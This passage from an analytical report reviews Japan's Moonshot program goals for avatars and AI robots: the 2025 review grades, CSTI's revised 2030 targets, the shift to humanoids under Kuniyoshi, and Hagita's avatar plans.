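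- Ueno's team had built a half-size inflatable living module. It had no clear plan for combining its many parts into one system, so the module went to Yoshida's project.

These decisions did not follow the grades given a few months earlier. Ueno and Morishima had each received an A, while Kunii, whose project survived and grew, had received a B. JST had called those grades interim because the projects were only about half a year old. The November review showed that Fukuda was willing to end projects he had chosen himself.

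Fukuda and 14 advisers gave the final grades in September 2025, shortly before all eight remaining projects ended. JST's *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（事後評価）について（目標３）* lists five S grades, one A and two Bs. Shimoda received an S partly for treating patients with Parkinson's disease or writer's cramp, many of whom improved somewhat. Ushiku's team greatly improved the yield of compounds an AI had proposed, but received a B because it had not shown how AI could replace or supplement a researcher's intuition. That autumn, outside reviewers were less satisfied with the program as a whole.

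### A care robot, a robot scientist and a simulated Moon

AIREC has two arms that can each carry 20 kilograms, and its hands can make fine movements. Sugano's team tested the second prototype in rooms built to resemble a home, a hospital and a café, where it cooked, wiped surfaces and helped people walk and eat. The following year, AIREC helped a person sit up in bed. It estimated how the person's condition was changing and adjusted its movements and speech to match. The team also demonstrated AIREC moving a person into a wheelchair and putting socks on them.

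This is a wide range of tasks for one machine, and the final reviewers praised its high success rate after little training. JST did not give the rate. Its summaries also don't report how many people felt comfortable with AIREC, the measure used in the 2030 target for companion robots. The robot was still too large and heavy for everyday use.

There is more quantitative evidence for Harada's robot scientist, which proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, analyzes the result and proposes another hypothesis. Her team applied it to selected biology experiments, including a search for substances that could replace pesticides. Scientists had found two to four good materials in every 1,000 they tried, while the AI robot found two in seven. JST reported this as a 60-fold improvement. Seven trials are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but luck is an unlikely explanation. At the scientists'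 best rate, two or more successes would occur in about one of every 3,000 sets of seven trials. The comparison is fair only if both searches used the same standard for a good material.

The robot also found a growth medium that made plants grow 24% faster than the one scientists had found. It could examine tiny samples in one or two minutes instead of 30 hours, and it picked out moving cells a hundredth of a millimeter wide by predicting where they would go. These results come from a few chosen experiments. In March 2025 Fukuda listed two remaining tasks: combining the AI that reasons about science with the AI that moves the robot, and making the system work for other kinds of experiment.

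Yoshida's team tested its modular robots on a simulated lunar surface at JAXA, where they moved over uneven sand, changed shape to suit the task and unfolded a solar panel. The team later ran trials in Germany at LUNA, a test site of the European Space Agency and the German space center. Reviewers described the site as the closest on Earth to lunar conditions. As of March 2025, the program's lunar robots did not yet work autonomously, so the JAXA trial did not show that they could decide for themselves what to do.

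Nagatani's construction robots had come closer to that part of the aim, despite his lower grade. On a test field at Kyushu University, several machines worked together to move soil by themselves, using information from sensors around the site.

Two small robots reached the Moon in January 2024, when Japan's SLIM lander released them just before touching down. They photographed the lander and sent the picture directly to Earth. Researchers from Goal 3 had built both robots, but Fukuda presented the mission as part of the wider state of research and did not list it among his program's results.

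### Safety, ethics and law

Fukuda wanted robots to be 99.9999% safe, or to fail only once in a million attempts. He told his interviewer in 2022 that people make mistakes about twice in 100 attempts, a rate 20,000 times higher, but that society would never accept this from robots. He also said that robots must be able to tell right from wrong, and that experts were discussing regular inspections like those for cars. The program's published summaries do not report failure rates that can be compared with his standard.

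By 2023 researchers in the program were helping to write ethical standards for AI robots through the IEEE, and to revise ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, to cover their use in care homes. Hirata's project also turned data from care homes into computer models that left out personal information, so that other researchers could use the models.

In 2023, outside reviewers wanted a broader discussion across all the projects. In the year from April 2024, a study group on ethical, legal and social questions brought in four outside experts and met twice with each project. The group compiled the projects' shared problems in an internal report, and JST published an updated version in 2025. By then the eight projects were in their last year, so the public report came too late to change them much. The reviewers hoped it would help later research on similar robots.

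## What the 2025 reviews found and how the 2030 targets changed

JST reviewed both programs in two stages in the autumn of 2025. A panel of specialists first judged each program's technical work. Eight specialists met for Goal 1 on 23 September, and five met for Goal 3 on 2 October. The same eight-member governing committee then considered each program as a whole on 27 November, so a difference in judges cannot fully explain why the final verdicts were so far apart.

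### The verdicts on the two programs

JST reported that Goal 1 had met all its 2025 milestones and that its results were far better than expected. The reviewers thought Japan had an outstanding international lead in avatar research. They praised Hagita's energetic supervision and the trials at the Osaka Expo and the robot café. They also wanted a clearer explanation of how the in-body technology would reach patients and how avatars would raise productivity. The 2025 milestones had not required anyone to measure productivity gains.

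Hagita and his advisers had graded the seven projects in August. Ishiguro, Kanai, Arai and Yamanishi each received an S, and the other three each received an A. Two of the A grades came with conditions. Shimpo had to reorganize and strengthen his work on authentication. Matsumura had to bring in new people because he did not yet have a full plan for networks that let many operators share many avatars.

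The reviewers concluded that the prospects for some Goal 3 milestones were unclear, or that expected results had not arrived, for example because of events outside the program's control. According to JST, they credited Fukuda with proposing in 2020 to develop AI and robot bodies together, and with making frequent site visits that led to new research. But they saw a gap between his concept and the projects' actual work, and doubted that the concept had reached the researchers. They found that many projects had done little beyond developing their own hardware and control software, and that there was too little integration even for a program in its fifth year.

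This is compatible with the five S grades that Fukuda's own panel had just given, because the panel graded each project against its own plan, and eight projects can each succeed without producing a larger result together. The selection of projects was probably part of the problem. Fukuda had chosen them to cover as wide a range of robots as possible, and a swarm for exploring lunar caves has little hardware in common with a care robot.

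CSTI's review was milder. According to Cabinet Office minutes, CSTI heard from both directors on 24 April 2025, five months before the outside panels met. Its assessment of Goal 3, drafted by the Cabinet Office, described progress as "steady" on all three 2030 targets, citing the prototype care robots, the robot scientist's search for substances that make plants hardier, and the solar-panel test on JAXA's simulated Moon. CSTI assessed whether each line of work had moved toward its target, while JST's reviewers also considered whether the lines were being integrated.

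For Goal 1, CSTI found progress beyond expectations. According to the Cabinet Office text, one person had operated 20 avatars on simple tasks. The software platform could connect more than 100 avatars doing different tasks, and 1,000 in simulation.

### What CSTI deleted and added

On 28 November 2025 CSTI continued both programs and replaced all their targets for 2030. It left the 2050 targets alone.

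| Subject | Original target for 2030 | Revised target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: avatar infrastructure | One person operates 10 or more avatars on one task, as fast and as accurately as a single avatar | Several people operate 10 or more avatars or robots on several tasks, using safe and reliable infrastructure |
| Goal 1: life with avatars | Anyone who wishes can augment their abilities for specific tasks; researchers propose a new way of life | Researchers demonstrate remote work with avatars that talk, hold things and move, and that could attract private investment |
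| Goal 1: brain signals | None | Researchers show that reading imagined letters and images can help disabled people communicate, and secure money for clinical trials |
| Goal 1: inside the body | None | Researchers communicate with avatars in the body, demonstrate a treatment with few side effects, and secure money for clinical trials |
| Goal 3: robots among people | Robots behave well with people under certain conditions, and over 90% of people feel comfortable with them | Deleted |
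| Goal 3: robots in science | An automated system helps to find scientific principles and solutions for specific problems | Deleted |
| Goal 3: robots in difficult places | Robots work unattended, under human supervision, in specific circumstances | Deleted |
| Goal 3: humanoid prototype | None | With human support, a general-purpose humanoid completes a series of tasks at a specific site, adapts to changes, and could attract private investment |
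| Goal 3: foundations | None | Researchers establish the basics for a humanoid that can handle any situation |

CSTI explained the revision as a whole but not the individual changes. For both goals, it wanted technology by 2030 that would attract large private investment. This aim is in tension with the outside review of Goal 3, which criticized some projects for concentrating on near-term business instead of looking toward 2050.

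The revision raised the Goal 1 target only in part, although the Cabinet Office called it an upward revision. Operators now have to manage several tasks, and the infrastructure has to be safe and reliable enough for general use. But CSTI removed the condition that one person control ten avatars as quickly and accurately as one. Under a literal reading, five people with two avatars each would meet the new number. That team would at best double its output per worker, whereas the original target implied a tenfold increase.

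The old target on human abilities was so broad that reviewers could hardly check whether it had been met. Three targets replaced it, one for each of Hagita's three types of avatar. Two of the new targets are easier to check because they require the program to have money for clinical trials.

In Goal 3, the new focus on humanoids explains all three deletions. The 90% comfort target was the program's only numerical target. The revised text keeps the Japanese word for discomfort or awkwardness but uses it to describe how well the robot handles changes in practice, so a team could meet the revised target without asking anyone how the robot makes them feel.

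CSTI dropped the science target although it had just found progress steady. Laboratories remain on its list of possible sites, along with factories, hospitals, care facilities, homes and disaster areas. But a humanoid could meet the new target by washing glassware in a laboratory, without contributing to any discovery. The 2050 target of an automated system for scientific discovery therefore no longer has its own intermediate target.

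The third deletion changes the human role from supervision to support. This makes the new target partly easier, because a helper may step in often, whereas a supervisor watches a robot that works by itself. But the target is also harder to meet because the robot has to finish a whole series of tasks when conditions change.

### The argument for a human shape

CSTI first pointed to competition from the United States and China, where groups were connecting generative AI to humanoids and testing them as guards and stocktakers in factories and warehouses. It expected a huge market and thought Japan could lead if its AI researchers worked with its strong robotics researchers. CSTI also argued that a robot needs a human shape to fit in completely with its surroundings, because people design objects, tools and buildings for the human body.

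In his July 2026 plan, *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*, Kuniyoshi wrote, for example, that robots with tracks or four legs may need special designs, or altered buildings, to cope with stairs, ladders and narrow passages. He wrote that a humanoid could also open doors, press switches and use hand tools as they are.

This is persuasive for homes, hospitals and building sites, but much weaker for other places where Fukuda's robots worked. Lunar caves weren't built for people, and a robot that sorts cells a hundredth of a millimeter wide gains nothing from a humanlike hand. Even in care, Hirata's robots could change shape and stiffness to suit the person they were supporting, which is difficult for a humanoid. CSTI partly accepted these limits, since it hoped researchers would keep exploring uses in science, at disaster sites and on the Moon.

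The best argument against Fukuda's variety of machines is that each kind needs its own hardware, control software and training data. The outside reviewers had also complained that results stayed within projects, and a common body would make those results easier to combine.

The market evidence is not yet conclusive. Kuniyoshi cited forecasts that humanoid sales would rise from about 1.5 billion dollars in 2025 to nearly 8.8 trillion in 2050. He also counted 6,624 humanoids shipped for entertainment in 2025 and 1,656 for manufacturing. He could confirm none shipped for homes, care, farming, construction or disaster work, where a human shape should help most.

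### From Fukuda to Kuniyoshi

In its October 2025 call for new projects, JST named Kuniyoshi, who directs an AI research center at the University of Tokyo, while Fukuda was still director. In his selection policy, *ムーンショット目標3【PDの方針】* (2025), Kuniyoshi already asked for humanoids and quoted the revised 2030 targets as drafts. The governing committee met on 27 November, CSTI made its decision the next day, and Kuniyoshi took office on 1 December, the first day of the program's sixth year. Fukuda had served about five years, the normal length of a director's term.

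The committee therefore gave its verdict after the main decisions about Goal 3 had been made. CSTI's argument for human-shaped robots also predated its decision. Kuniyoshi's October briefing for applicants, *ムーンショット目標3 後期プロジェクトマネージャー公募説明* (2025), quotes that argument almost word for word from a draft of the government's research concept.

Kuniyoshi added a demanding definition of success, which he called "true general autonomy". A robot should be able to do whatever a person can, and move to a new task without further training and adjustment. He thought existing humanoids fell well short of this because they managed particular tasks only after enormous amounts of training.

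He asked applicants to specify a task, the conditions in which the robot would do it, and the disturbances it would have to overcome. His example was dressing someone. The robot takes clothes from a drawer, unfolds and unbuttons them, helps the person put them on and does up the buttons. The conditions include the type of clothing, how it is folded and the person's position. The disturbances could be clothes missing from the drawer, a button coming undone or a sleeve that is inside out.

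Kuniyoshi shared Fukuda's belief that intelligence depends on the body, and differed from him mainly in his choice of machines. He pointed to machines that walk stably on two legs without electronic control, relying only on the physics of their bodies and the ground. He wanted researchers to use physics in the same way for useful work, so that robots would need less computation and energy. He also wanted robots to learn on the spot from little data, and contrasted this with the large-scale simulation common in the United States.

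### The fourteen new projects

Kuniyoshi selected 14 of 53 applicants. Three lead "integrated" projects, which develop a whole robot and its intelligence and can receive up to 3 billion yen each over five years. Four lead "specialized" projects on part of the problem, with a limit of 1 billion yen.

| Project manager | Type | Aim for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tetsuya Ogata, Waseda University | Integrated | AIREC changes an adult's diaper, including turning, cleaning and dressing the person |
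| Kento Kawaharazuka, University of Tokyo | Integrated | Humanoids help with house moves, do unfamiliar housework and pass skills to one another |
| Kensuke Harada, Osaka University | Integrated | A humanoid attaches loads to cranes, and maintains and inspects test pieces every day by itself |
| Sho Sakaino, University of Tsukuba | Specialized | A robot does at least ten non-routine jobs and starts a new one within a day |
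| Takahiro Nozaki, Keio University | Specialized | A robot that learns from touch completes tasks in food processing, construction and care |
| Mitsuhiro Hayashibe, Tohoku University | Specialized | A robot does at least three kinds of two-armed farm work |
| Jun Morimoto, Kyoto University | Specialized | A humanoid builds on its own experience to acquire new skills |

The other seven are small "elemental" projects, each receiving up to 100 million yen over three years, with a possible two-year extension. Their topics include touch sensors for a robot's whole body, hands that mechanically limit dangerous force, and wheeled feet. More than half of the 14 managers are in their forties or younger, which partly meets CSTI's demand for a new generation of research leaders by 2028. Kawaharazuka is a lecturer at the center Kuniyoshi directs, so that project especially needs independent review.

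AIREC is the project from Fukuda's portfolio that most clearly continues in the new one. Ogata's project has the same name as Sugano's and, according to JST, still uses deep predictive learning, now together with large pretrained robot models. None of Fukuda's eleven project managers leads a project in the new portfolio, and no new project is about the Moon or automated science. Four of the five projects that had just received an S grade have no direct successor.

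The new projects started around August 2026, about eight months after the old ones ended, and have funding for a little over four years. By 2028 a prototype should complete at least one task that earlier robots could not do, despite some disturbances. By 2030 it should do at least two kinds of work at real sites, with human support, even when items are missing or in a different place. A robot could meet the 2030 target after separate training for each job, so Kawaharazuka's unfamiliar housework and Sakaino's one-day limit are better tests of general autonomy.

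Kuniyoshi also asked for more money to build additional prototypes and add research topics. One of the topics was robots that can decide what to do when communications fail, a problem Fukuda had given as a reason for autonomy in space. The Strategy Promotion Council approved Kuniyoshi's plan on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office reported that the council also raised the need for extra funding and closer links with other public and private work.

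### Hagita's plan for 2026 to 2030

Hagita kept all seven of his project managers. In *目標１「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」* (2026), the plan he presented on 5 March, he made Ishiguro responsible for the infrastructure and for socio CAs, Kanai for brain-controlled avatars, and Arai for avatars in the body. These leaders get funding priority. About 35% of all funding goes to work across projects, which the outside reviewers had wanted him to strengthen.

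He also kept the number of users as a measure but replaced the number of industries with an index that balances what avatars produce against the operators' mental and physical health. Hagita said the industry count had almost served its purpose, since projects had reached nine of the ten industries planned for 2030. The index would be more informative about avatars' value, but Hagita still has to work out how to measure the balance for individual people.

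By 2028, groups of people operating several avatars should raise productivity in fields such as finance, retail and real estate. The technology should also help people who cannot live independently, and let users monitor their health. By 2030 Hagita wants to launch two services:

- The first would help people work, including older people, disabled people and people abroad. Hagita wants to try it in manufacturing, where entering and leaving a clean room can take more than 30 minutes. An operator outside could use an avatar already in the room.
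- The second would help people who can no longer look after themselves. They would use brain signals to direct avatars or AI robots, and devices in the body would monitor their health. Hagita calls the aim "End of Kaigo", the Japanese word for nursing care.

The council questioned Hagita closely, according to Cabinet Office minutes. Ryo Sudo, an engineer who advises another government research program, asked how much more productive avatars would be than ordinary automation. Hagita answered that he could not yet give a figure. He said manufacturers had told him that even a fully automated factory needs someone to take charge when problems occur, and he thought avatars could also make work more satisfying. These are reasons to compare avatars with ordinary automation, but they do not show that avatars would be more productive.

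Takaaki Umezawa, a business executive, asked whether avatars inside and outside the body used the same control system. Hagita said they did not need to, and that researchers were developing separate methods for all three types. This weakens the case for treating the three types as one field, although they can still share users and safety rules. Two other members wanted to see scientific papers, partly to compare Japan with China. Hagita said his results were rising quickly and promised to send the data.

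The council approved Hagita's plan in March. To meet CSTI's demand for better management of the in-body research, he planned to add two advisers and give his deputy, Hiroaki Kitano, a larger role.

### An operator or an autonomous robot

At the March meeting, Hagita said that the United States and China concentrated on autonomous robots, while Japan was strong in customer service through remotely operated avatars. Kuniyoshi wants a robot that needs no operator. If he succeeds, employers will have less reason to pay people to run avatars, and Hagita's best argument for avatars will be that they let people work who otherwise could not. If robots still fail in unfamiliar situations, someone will have to take over, and Goal 1's infrastructure would let them do it remotely.

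The revised targets allow this. Goal 1's operators may control "avatars or robots", and Goal 3's humanoid may have human support. Hagita planned a joint demonstration in 2030 where avatars and AI robots would work together at a particular site. He also proposed that people operate Goal 3's robots through Goal 1's system and that the programs share the resulting data. Kuniyoshi's July 2026 plan was more tentative. He called remote operation of his humanoids one possible form of cooperation and left the details to further talks with Hagita.

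Kuniyoshi described learning from large amounts of remote-operation data as the main Chinese method, and wanted Goal 3 to stand out by needing little data. The shared recordings of skilled operators would probably help his robots reach the 2030 target sooner, but relying on them more would make the robots' success weaker evidence for his approach.
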